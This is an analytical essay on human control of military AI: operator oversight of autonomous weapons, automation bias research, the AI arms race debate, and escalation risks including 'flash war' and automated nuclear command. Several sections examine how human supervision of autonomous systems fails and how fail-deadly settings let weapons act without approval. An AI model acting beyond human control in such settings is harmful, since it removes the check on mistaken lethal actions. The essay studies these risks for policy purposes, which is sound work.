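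Scharre's model of a good division of labor is the US Army's C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software draws a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. In theory it could work lawfully and safely by itself, but an operator still has to confirm that each target really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, while the operator may notice something its designers didn't plan for. Scharre relies on one operator's description, though, and by that account the operator "just presses the button" that authorizes the shot. This step could be a real check or a formality, depending on what the operator can see and how long there is to look.

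People can also be in the loop for reasons that have little to do with preventing accidents. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list roles that include justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and providing someone to hold accountable. They warn that adding a person to patch a machine's flaws can be a trap. An officer whose name is on every strike may provide full accountability and still be unable to stop an accident.

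### The human as circuit breaker

Scharre compares the person who approves each engagement to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. After the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, US regulators introduced rules that halt trading if a price falls too quickly. The halt stops one bad trade from setting off thousands of others before anyone can think, though it doesn't prevent the first. The pause for approval between shots likewise stops a weapon's first bad shot from leading to many more.

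Scharre says this happened with the Patriot in 2003, when operators failed to prevent two shootdowns of friendly aircraft but quickly regained control afterwards. He thinks a battery that nobody could stop could have hit more of them, because the conditions that led to the first misidentification would probably have recurred.

The two kinds of breaker differ in an important way. An exchange halts trading automatically when the price crosses a set line, and it did so more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. A human breaker has to notice that something is wrong. Take the hypothetical 20-round gun from the discussion of damage potential, now waiting for approval before each shot, and suppose a fault makes it propose only wrong targets. The operator approves the first and then, after every wrong shot, has a chance *q* of realizing the mistake and refusing the next. The average number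 of wrong shots is

(1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰) / *q*

An operator who notices a wrong shot nine times in ten allows about one on average, and one who notices half the time allows two. If the chance of noticing is one in ten, the average rises to almost nine. If the operator never notices, the gun empties its magazine, as it would with nobody in the loop. Scharre accepts the point in principle, writing that unwarranted trust of the kind Patriot crews showed would leave a human in the loop "in name only". He calls for training and a culture in which operators take an active part.

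### When the link goes dead

A person can't interrupt a weapon that is out of contact, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if it loses contact. Scharre sets out three options for uncrewed vehicles. Here, "fail-safe" refers to the vehicle's behavior rather than the operator's role.

| Setting | What it may attack while out of contact | How it may defend itself |
|---|---|---|
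| Fail-safe | Only targets that people approved beforehand | Jamming and other non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Only targets that people approved beforehand | Limited, proportionate lethal force |
| Fail-deadly | New targets that nobody has approved | Lethal force |

The first option keeps the vehicle semi-autonomous, the second makes it autonomous only in self-defense, and the third makes it autonomous in attack as well. Supervised defenses pose a similar choice, because a gun that loses contact with its supervisor can stop or keep firing.

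Scharre thinks the middle setting may be justified, since an uncrewed aircraft that can't shoot back is easy to shoot down. He is more doubtful about fail-deadly weapons for attack, though he allows that they might sometimes reduce the overall risk to friendly forces. He says little about how the fail-deadly setting lets an enemy who jams the link choose when the weapon can attack without permission, which may be just when the operator would have refused.

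Some designers might want to cut the link so that hackers can't use it. Scharre calls this a strange choice. Malware can still get in during maintenance, for instance on a USB drive, and without the link the operator would have no way to regain control of the weapon.

### Danzig's doubts

Danzig argues that, for technology in general, interactions among complex, opaque and novel systems will produce accidents, sabotage and effects nobody designed, and that the US military will sometimes lose control of what it builds. These interactions become more numerous and complex as other countries acquire the same technology. This helps explain his word "declining", because the operator has more to follow each year with no more attention to give it.

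In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, he argued that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late, so designers have to build in the safeguards from the start. He said the people who make the mistakes are often quite smart, but the technologies are so opaque that "there's a limit to our understanding". Tests can't fully prepare them either, because no exercise reproduces everything an enemy will do.

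His historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. Germany's mobilization plan relied on railways, telegraphs and a large bureaucracy, and its parts depended on each other so closely that nobody could change it at short notice. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him no. Although he was formally in charge, he could go to war only in the way the plan laid out.

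The same article adds that pilots and missile crews now learn most of what they know from screens, after computers have combined the data from many sensors. An operator who sees only this processed information is not really an independent check on it. If software wrongly traced a North Korean cyberattack on the US power grid to Russia, a president would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

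Scharre would have trouble with that case, because it involves a single decision. His circuit breaker limits how often a mistake is repeated, while Danzig worries about the first one. An operator who can see where a gun's many small shots land may well save lives on the second or third shot, even after missing the first error. A decision to go to war offers no second chance. Danzig has the better argument there, and also wherever the operator never finds out that the first strike was wrong.

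Danzig and Scharre are closer on remedies. Danzig wants engineers to include off switches that work without human attention. He mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program and shut itself down after a set time. A weapon with a similar timer would have a lower damage potential, in Scharre's sense, even if its operator weren't paying attention. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, supports Danzig's emphasis on design. In the cases it examines, software choices by procurement officials and contractors "set end-users up to fail".

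Doubts like Danzig's are now common. Advisers to the nuclear security group NTI (2025) worry that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient in nuclear command. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the arrangement creates a false sense of security. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion* (2026), Uri Maoz gives a reason close to Danzig's, that people don't really understand how AI works inside.

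### What would make control "meaningful"?

Diplomats had meanwhile been looking for a phrase that would exclude an operator who merely presses a button. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the phrase soon spread through the UN talks. In their 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre broke it into three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure they are acting lawfully. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, well enough for them to control its use effectively.

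The campaign group Article 36 wanted to base a new legal rule on the phrase, under which states would prohibit weapons that lacked such control over individual attacks. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favor a ban, asked for an operator who is fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, takes an active part in the decision, has time to deliberate and can quickly call the attack off.

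A cruise missile that flies for an hour toward fixed coordinates would probably fail that standard. Horowitz and Scharre objected to any standard so strict that it would condemn weapons militaries had long used without controversy. Their own version has the opposite problem of being too permissive. A crew that launches a Harpy after studying the area and how the weapon behaves could arguably claim an informed, conscious decision, even though nobody will choose the radar it hits. The terms "enough" information and "effective" training leave most of the dispute unresolved, which may be why the phrase was so popular.

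In 2016, Scharre argued that effective control requires an operator who can predict how the system will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and who can correct it when it does. Prediction matters most for weapons that nobody can recall, because the only real decision is whether to launch.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who sat on the CNAS task force, called meaningful human control "illusory" in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) and argued for meaningful human certification instead. People would decide whether a weapon was good enough before it was used in war, rather than supervise each shot. She thought autonomous weapons were not ready for fast-changing environments, but wanted work on them to continue because pilots make so many errors in those conditions. However, certification relies entirely on tests, and Scharre's and Danzig's main complaint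 is that tests miss things.

### What the experiments found

Automation bias, which the Army found in its Patriot crews, also appears in the laboratory. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Everyone had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students with only the gauges missed 3 percent of those events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

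Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the question in a military scenario in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own judgment also mattered. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the study is better evidence about who is prone to automation bias than about how often a missile crew would show it.

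A trial with doctors gives less reason than this pattern does to hope that education might solve the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to judge its output. All could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the doctors whose advice was sound. Experience may not help much either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias affects both experts and novices and resists training.

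These studies mostly measure whether people catch an error before acting on it, which is Danzig's concern. Evidence on how people react after seeing a machine fail is more relevant to Scharre's circuit breaker. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed them. An operator who has just seen a missile hit a friendly aircraft will probably hesitate over the next target. In calmer work the same reaction is a fault, because it leads people to abandon a tool that performs better than they do.

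### The chess analogy

Scharre proposes combining people and machines in "centaur warfighting", a name that comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov launched a form of the game in which a person and a computer play as a team. The computer checks for blunders, while the person sets the strategy and chooses between programs that disagree. Scharre wrote in 2016 that such teams were better than people or computers alone.

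A footnote considerably weakens that passage. Scharre wrote that in games where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds, the person already added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of longer games as computers improved, until people added no value however much time they had.

Chess has developed much as predicted in the footnote. In 2017 Zor, a program playing without human help, finished ahead of every human-machine team in an online tournament open to both. Late that year DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself. In a match against Stockfish, then among the strongest programs, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish later adopted a neural network and became far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person can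 still influence such a game, but rarely enough to beat an opponent with the same software.

This damages the case for people as essential operators. It does less damage to the case for the other two roles, because chess has almost no use for them. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and no move is immoral. In war, an enemy may do something that no training data includes, and there may be a church at the coordinates given for a radar. Scharre's argument is fairly good, but it needed an example in which the machine is better at the routine task and the person is there for what falls outside it.

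Kahn points out that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the climb more safely than they can. The pilots still have to watch the launch closely. The Navy has decided when the computer controls the aircraft and when the pilot does, and it has told the pilots in advance.

### When is the control real?

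Time matters most, because an operator can't intervene without it. Scharre describes a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only "the illusion of control". In a slow car, an alert driver could use the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Staying alert becomes harder when automation works well for long stretches. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists boredom, machine speed and, for remote supervisors, network delays among the reasons that supervision fails.

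Even with plenty of time, an operator needs information from outside the targeting software. The Kosovo crew avoided the church because a camera image contradicted their coordinates. If their screen had shown only a symbol marked "radar", they would have had no reason to turn away. A second sensor or a report from someone near the target is therefore more useful than another person looking at the same display.

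Training has to cover the rare moments when the automation stops working. On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft was flying normally, and within 11 seconds the pilots had correctly identified what they had lost. They then misread the aircraft's behavior and put it into a stall, and all 228 people aboard died. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described four decades ago: the more reliable the automation, the less practice people have when they must take over. Classroom warnings about bias, like those the doctors in Pakistan had received, cannot replace that practice.

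Crews of today's supervised defenses sit in the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon and are connected to it by wire. As a last resort, they can disable it by hand. A supervisor on another continent can stop it only through software, so one successful hack could make the weapon fire at the wrong targets and lock the supervisor out.

Few arrangements satisfy all four conditions. A C-RAM crew has training and access, but it has very little time and relies mostly on the system's own radar picture. A drone pilot watching a building for an hour has time and a camera, but depends on a radio link. An analyst who approves dozens of computer-generated targets in a shift may meet none of the conditions to any useful degree, despite formally being the human in the loop. Militaries could measure an operator's contribution by slipping false targets into exercises and counting how many the operator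 refuses.

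## Was there an AI arms race, and would winning it bring safety?

Danzig's doubts about human operators are part of a larger argument in *Technology Roulette*, that a military can win a technological competition and end up in more danger than before. In the summary that CNAS published with the report, he writes that superiority "is not synonymous with security". American officials usually defend the pursuit of superiority by saying that it strengthens deterrence. Danzig doesn't dispute this, but deterrence only influences people who are deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents.

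### Why superiority might add to the danger

In Danzig's view, pursuing superiority leads to more of the accidents he expects from complex technologies, because other countries soon copy what the leader invents, and many of them care less about safety than the United States does or spend less on it. Each American advance therefore eventually leads to more dangerous systems worldwide, including more that are handled carelessly. Some of the accidents will cross borders, as an escaped pathogen or a computer virus can.

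He draws on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. A Breaking Defense article that used his work and other sources gives the example of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would barely react. The fallout contaminated more than 600 people. The article also mentions the two nuclear bombs that fell on North Carolina in 1961 when a B-52 broke up in the air. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in both years, but its lead did not prevent either accident.

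Danzig thinks the mistake with digital systems was to depend on them before making them secure. Fixing them afterwards has been extremely expensive and may be impossible. Scharre drew the same lesson in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). He pointed to a 2018 Government Accountability Office audit, which found US weapons full of security flaws that testers could exploit with fairly simple tools. Program managers had not known about the flaws and dismissed the tests as unrealistic.

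Danzig's claim that technology "almost invariably" spreads soon after its invention is too strong for nuclear weapons, his most dramatic historical example. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, but after eighty years only nine countries have nuclear weapons, mostly because the fissile material is hard to make. Software is much easier to copy, so the claim fits AI better.

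He doesn't ask the United States to give up its lead, and he admits that nobody can reliably estimate how much accident risk comes with it. He wants the military to expect accidents and plan for them, using some of the effort it now puts into preparing for attacks. He thinks engineers should design systems to fail less destructively and recover quickly, not just to perform well. He also wants the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, through agreed accident reporting, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

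There was some precedent for such help. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. But the locks made warheads safer without making them more powerful, whereas testing that keeps an AI weapon from hitting the wrong target also makes it more effective. If the Pentagon taught China to test military AI, it would probably improve Chinese weapons. Sharing accident reports and contingency plans would give away less, so that part of Danzig's proposal is more plausible.

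One could reply to Danzig that a country with a comfortable lead has time to finish its tests, while a country that has fallen behind will be tempted to skip them. Danzig's view that technology spreads quickly implies that such leads won't last. He may be right about that, but he shows only that superiority doesn't prevent accidents. The United States might be no safer in second place, behind a country whose safety standards he considers lower.

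### Why Scharre rejected the term

*Killer Apps* was subtitled *The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race*, but Scharre was mainly concerned with what happens when governments believe they are in one. He worried more about everyone rushing to deploy unsafe systems than about falling behind. He imagined an AI system that could break into enemy networks undetected. The first government to use it would gain a great deal, so a government that suspected a rival of building one might cut short its own tests, even if the suspicion was wrong.

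In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that the term "arms race" was inaccurate as well as harmful. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that countries were not spending on it as they do in an arms race. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more countries to be increasing their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defense policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 percent and as high as 20 to 25 percent.

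Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence, but that military AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal year 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total of over $700 billion.

Scharre's comparison works even though that figure is a share of the budget and Wallace's test concerns growth. A small budget line can double every year, but Wallace was measuring total military spending, which AI was too small to affect much. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent, AI spending would have had to increase by $35 billion in one year, to eight times its size. Scharre called such estimates crude, and he gave no figure for China, so he had tested only one of the two countries.

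Other writers had already looked for a better description. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, described how AI might leave countries less secure as each tried to protect itself. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, argued that a mixture of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better. Horowitz was more willing to call it a race. In Foreign Policy (2018), he described China and the United States as the current leaders of a race that also included countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. He thought so many competitors would give more governments a reason to go it alone.

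### How competition could make weapons less safe

Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma. The political scientist Charles Glaser had pointed out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem if the rival responds in a way that leaves both countries worse off. They may waste money and end up with the same balance of power. They may also make war itself worse, as happened in the First World War, when Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much. Scharre thought automation could have a similar result if each side had to match the other's speed until people could no longer control the fighting.

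His other concern was a race to the bottom on safety, in which militaries skip tests to field AI systems before their rivals do. Militaries already accept many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like an airplane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19.

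Slow bureaucracies can also take shortcuts. The F-35 took 25 years to go from initial concept to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight.

These cases show that militaries cut corners on testing, but not that foreign competition is the reason. The V-22's program manager blamed a funding deadline, and no other country was about to field a rival tiltrotor. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the same journal as Scharre's, lists several domestic causes of misplaced confidence in new weapons, including rivalry between the armed services and program managers who misrepresent the weapons' prospects to win resources. Scharre's examples of competition leading to accidents are commercial ones, self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, and he says only that competition may have played a role. If the pressure is mostly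 domestic, talks with China will do little to relieve it, and the Pentagon would do better to strengthen its own testing, Scharre's first recommendation.

### Test fully or deploy early?

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when foreign competition could have the effect Scharre feared. Two states, A and B, each have a new military AI system and must decide whether to test it fully or deploy it early. A state that deploys early while the other is still testing gains 4 from its lead, and the state left behind loses 6. A state that deploys early also lowers its own payoff by 3, because of expected accidents, and the other state's by 1. If both deploy early, neither gets a lead, but both suffer the accidents.

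| | B tests fully | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 1 |
| **A deploys early** | A: 1, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A does better by deploying early whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 1 instead of 0, and if B deploys early, A loses 4 instead of 7. B is in the same position, so both deploy early and each loses 4, although each would have lost nothing if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

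Now suppose a state loses 5 instead of 3 from its own accidents. A state that deploys early by itself ends up with −1, so it would rather test as long as the other does. If the other deploys early, it will still follow, because it loses 6 by deploying early too and 7 by testing. Both states can therefore keep testing, provided each trusts the other to do so. If each state loses more than 6 from its own accidents, it should test whatever its rival does.

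Cooperation is therefore possible whenever both states believe that accidents would hurt them more than a lead would help them. Some openness about testing may then be enough to reassure them. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, two states that expect to compete repeatedly can keep testing if each would respond to an early deployment by deploying early from then on. With the numbers in the table, this works if each round matters at least a fifth as much to them as the one before. But each state must be able to see whether the other tested, and militaries do much of their testing in secret.

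States also act on their estimates of the harm accidents will do, and nobody knows the accident rate of a system still in development. Scharre adds that organizations may distort their own view of the risk, as sociologists have said NASA did before the *Challenger* disaster. If the true harm from accidents is 5 and officials on both sides believe it is 3, they will deploy early when they could have cooperated. This is a good reason to follow Scharre's advice that the United States discuss the risks openly, invest visibly in testing and avoid claims of an arms race.

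The game also partly supports Danzig's case for working with opponents, because neither state takes account of the harm its accidents do to the other. But help that reduces the harm an opponent suffers from its own accidents also makes that opponent more tempted to deploy early.

### Did CNAS want the United States to hurry or to be careful?

Other CNAS work from these years urged the United States to compete harder. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania argued that China had become a peer competitor and might be able to overtake the United States in AI. The title comes from some Chinese scholars' idea that combat will one day move too fast for humans to make decisions. *The American AI Century* (2019), a blueprint for national policy, called for federal spending on AI research to reach $25 billion a year by 2025.

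The people who urged speed often also urged caution. Scharre and Horowitz helped write *The American AI Century*. Kania argued in Defense One (2018) that the pursuit of AI was more than an arms race, and Scharre cited her report in 2021 when he warned that people could lose control of the fighting. Flournoy co-wrote both a 2020 study on how the Pentagon should improve its testing of AI and *Sharpening the U.S. Military's Edge*, which CNAS (2021) listed in the same digest as Work's principles for preserving human responsibility.

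These positions are compatible if research and deployment can proceed at different speeds. A government can spend more on scientists, computers and test ranges without rushing any weapon into service. Scharre argues that reliable weapons are a military advantage in the long run, and that the United States should shape the competition instead of withdrawing from it. In Government Matters' *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), he also discussed the need to use the technology better than adversaries do.

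In practice the two aims are harder to combine. A Chinese officer who reads an American plan for leadership in AI has no reason to assume that the extra money will go to test ranges. Scharre warned that the perception of a race can be enough to make countries cut corners, so reports that urge the United States to stay ahead may add to that pressure, whatever they say about safety. American officials may also pay more attention to the call for speed. Scharre told TIME that his worry about accidents is a minority view in national security, where people tend to prioritize staying ahead of competitors.

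### The budgets for 2025 to 2027

Scharre's figure of $5 billion is badly out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), that was 42 percent more than the year before. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from the $225.9 million it received in fiscal 2026.

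By those figures, the office's budget would grow more than 240-fold, but mostly because the Pentagon is counting more under it. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request combines all of the department's unmanned efforts, including procurement, maintenance and training. The Pentagon's broader totals show the trend better, though each covers something different.

| Fiscal year | Category in the Pentagon's request | Amount |
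|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Artificial intelligence | About $1.8 billion |
| 2026 | Autonomy and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | Autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics | $53.6 billion |

Much of this money is not for AI. The 2027 sum would also pay for drone production, operator training and a supply network, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that most of the sum still depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills with a simple majority in the Senate. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the whole defense request depends on reconciliation.

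If Congress approved the full request, US military spending would grow much faster than Wallace's threshold, even after inflation, but AI would not be the main cause. The $54.6 billion is 3.6 percent of the request, about five times the share Scharre found for AI in 2020. Even if all of it were new money spent on AI, it would account for only about an eighth of the proposed increase.

Chinese spending is much harder to judge. China's official defense budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, the same rate as in the two years before and below Wallace's 10 percent. Foreign analysts generally believe that this budget omits some military spending, and Beijing doesn't publish a separate figure for military AI. Wallace's definition also requires rivalry to be the cause of the growth. The Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, justified the US request by saying that drones are changing the battlefield.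 The Pentagon could have learned that from the war in Ukraine, without any prompting from China. Scharre was right on the US figures he had in 2021. His conclusion is less secure now, but there is still no public evidence that both countries are in an arms race over AI.

Including commercial spending would make the totals far larger but would not settle whether there was an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading AI companies compete for profit and market share and do not build weapons. Scharre left their spending out for much the same reason. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he estimated that AI accounted for roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget and described the rivalry with China as a competition over who adopts the technology best.

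His concern about testing doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom Lawfare quotes, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't do quite what people want. In the game above, that is a reason to deploy early if China does, but not while China is still testing. In May 2025 Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half, citing savings and duplicated work.

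The closest real case to the race Scharre described is Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops by fielding thousands of autonomous drones within two years. DroneXL (2026) reports that Replicator struggled to meet its targets and repeatedly failed tests. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command, where it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The tests did their job by exposing problems, but the new group would buy far more drones than Replicator did, with a smaller testing office to check them.

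## How could military AI make war or nuclear escalation more likely?

A drone that malfunctions near a rival's warships could start a fight that neither government wanted. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, because equipment malfunctions or a soldier makes a mistake. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately without realizing that its rival will think it has crossed a line. CNAS authors thought military AI could cause both, and could also tempt leaders to start wars deliberately, even if every machine worked as designed.

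### Combat faster than human decisions

Some American writers call war at machine speed "hyperwar", an idea much like the "battlefield singularity" of the Chinese scholars Kania studied. Horowitz and Scharre explain in *AI and International Stability* (2021) how militaries could end up fighting this way against their own wishes. Suppose one side lets software fire without approval and saves a few seconds in every engagement. The other side's crews, who still approve each shot, start to lose, so their commanders remove the approval step too. If a missile then hits the wrong ship, the rival's software may fire back, and several exchanges may follow before any commander knows the first shot was a mistake. Leaders would also find it harder to end a war while machines kept fighting faster than people could respond.

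As deputy secretary of defense, Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Horowitz and Scharre add that the same pressure to decide quickly could affect a headquarters where officers still sign every order. If the enemy's staff can use software to plan an attack in minutes, officers who take an hour to check their own software's advice may feel they have to stop checking.

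The argument applies to some kinds of combat more than others. In missile defense and cyber operations, a few seconds can decide the outcome. A fleet still needs days to cross the Pacific, which gives leaders time to think no matter how fast their computers are. But a fast exchange between a few ships could start a war that then continues at the usual pace.

### The flash crash and the "flash war"

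On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, an automated program began selling a large block of stock futures without regard to price or time. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the sale took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices plunged.

The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged a London-based trader with market manipulation, and an official at a regulatory agency called him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Independent researchers found that several causes probably combined. Scharre could use the case without settling the dispute because most analyses found that automated trading had at least made the fall worse.

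He inferred that rival military systems could interact in the same way, which he and others have since called a "flash war". Competitors don't share their algorithms, so nobody can test how their systems will behave together. For example, two navies' patrol drones might work properly in every exercise, but when they meet, one might turn to avoid a collision and the other might classify the turn as an attack run. Each response might then trigger a stronger one.

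Scharre concedes an important difference between stock markets and war. Regulators can halt trading, but war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'". In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike can't be undone that way.

That difference makes a flash war more dangerous than a flash crash, but a flash war is also less likely because trading programs interact all day, whereas rival weapons seldom meet and usually aren't authorized to fire when they do. A flash war would require many armed systems close together, all with authority to respond.

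### Orders that a machine can't interpret

Governments often give their forces in disputed areas vague orders, such as Horowitz and Scharre's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A ship's captain can work out what this means when a fishing boat strays across a claimed boundary, and may disregard an order that no longer makes sense. A drone can only follow its programmed rules, so leaders who send one into a crisis commit themselves to actions they may not want when the time comes.

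In 2021 the two authors wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. That part of the argument is now dated, because language models can explain what such an order means and suggest how a captain might carry it out. But a model that can explain restraint won't necessarily recommend it under pressure, and researchers have since begun to test this in simulated crises.

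### Why leaders might misjudge a war

Horowitz and Scharre feared that military AI would make it harder for leaders to judge their relative strength. Analysts can count an enemy's tanks and ships from satellite photographs, but they can't see how good its software is. Two drone fleets that look identical may perform very differently in combat, and one software update may change which is better. Horowitz and Scharre also thought leaders might take more risks with uncrewed forces because fewer of their own people would die.

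A standard model of bargaining, associated with the political scientist James Fearon, shows why both effects matter. Suppose, for illustration, that two states dispute something worth 100 to each. A state that goes to war expects to gain its chance of winning times 100, minus its losses from fighting. A peaceful settlement has to give each side at least what it expects from war, so no settlement is possible if the two expectations add up to more than 100.

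| Each side's estimate of its own chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | What each expects from war | Total | Can they settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 15 | 45 | 90 | Yes |
| 70 percent | 15 | 55 | 110 | No |
| 60 percent | 5 | 55 | 110 | No |

In the first row, both sides are overconfident, since their estimated chances of winning add up to 120 percent, but they would lose enough by fighting that they can still settle. In the second row, hidden software has made them more overconfident. In the third, uncrewed forces have reduced what they would lose by fighting. Either change alone rules out a settlement.

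AI could also have the opposite effect in both cases. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that it might help intelligence agencies measure foreign forces more accurately, which would bring the two estimates closer together. Uncrewed forces can also make restraint easier. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found restraint harder to justify if a pilot had died.

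### Automation in nuclear forces

Horowitz and colleagues apply these concerns to nuclear weapons, where militaries have used automation for decades. They mostly discuss older software that follows written rules. In 2019, they considered machine learning too immature for nuclear uses and doubted that cautious bureaucracies would adopt it early.

Nobody has data on what comes before a surprise nuclear attack, a problem for early warning that better software can't easily solve. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to retaliate. During the Cold War, the KGB had a computer program, VRYAN, meant to warn Soviet leaders when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send it information that matched what their leaders already believed, so its output seemed to confirm those beliefs. The leaders,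 many of them engineers, may have trusted the output more because it was numerical.

The best-known example in command and control is Perimeter, a Soviet system sometimes called the "dead hand". Former officers disagree about how automatic it was and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, it would wait about 15 minutes to an hour. It would then pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could send up rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

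The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which seems odd if the purpose was to deter an attack. Former officers said the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain. Automation might therefore have reduced the pressure to launch early, while also removing several layers of people who could have stopped a mistaken launch.

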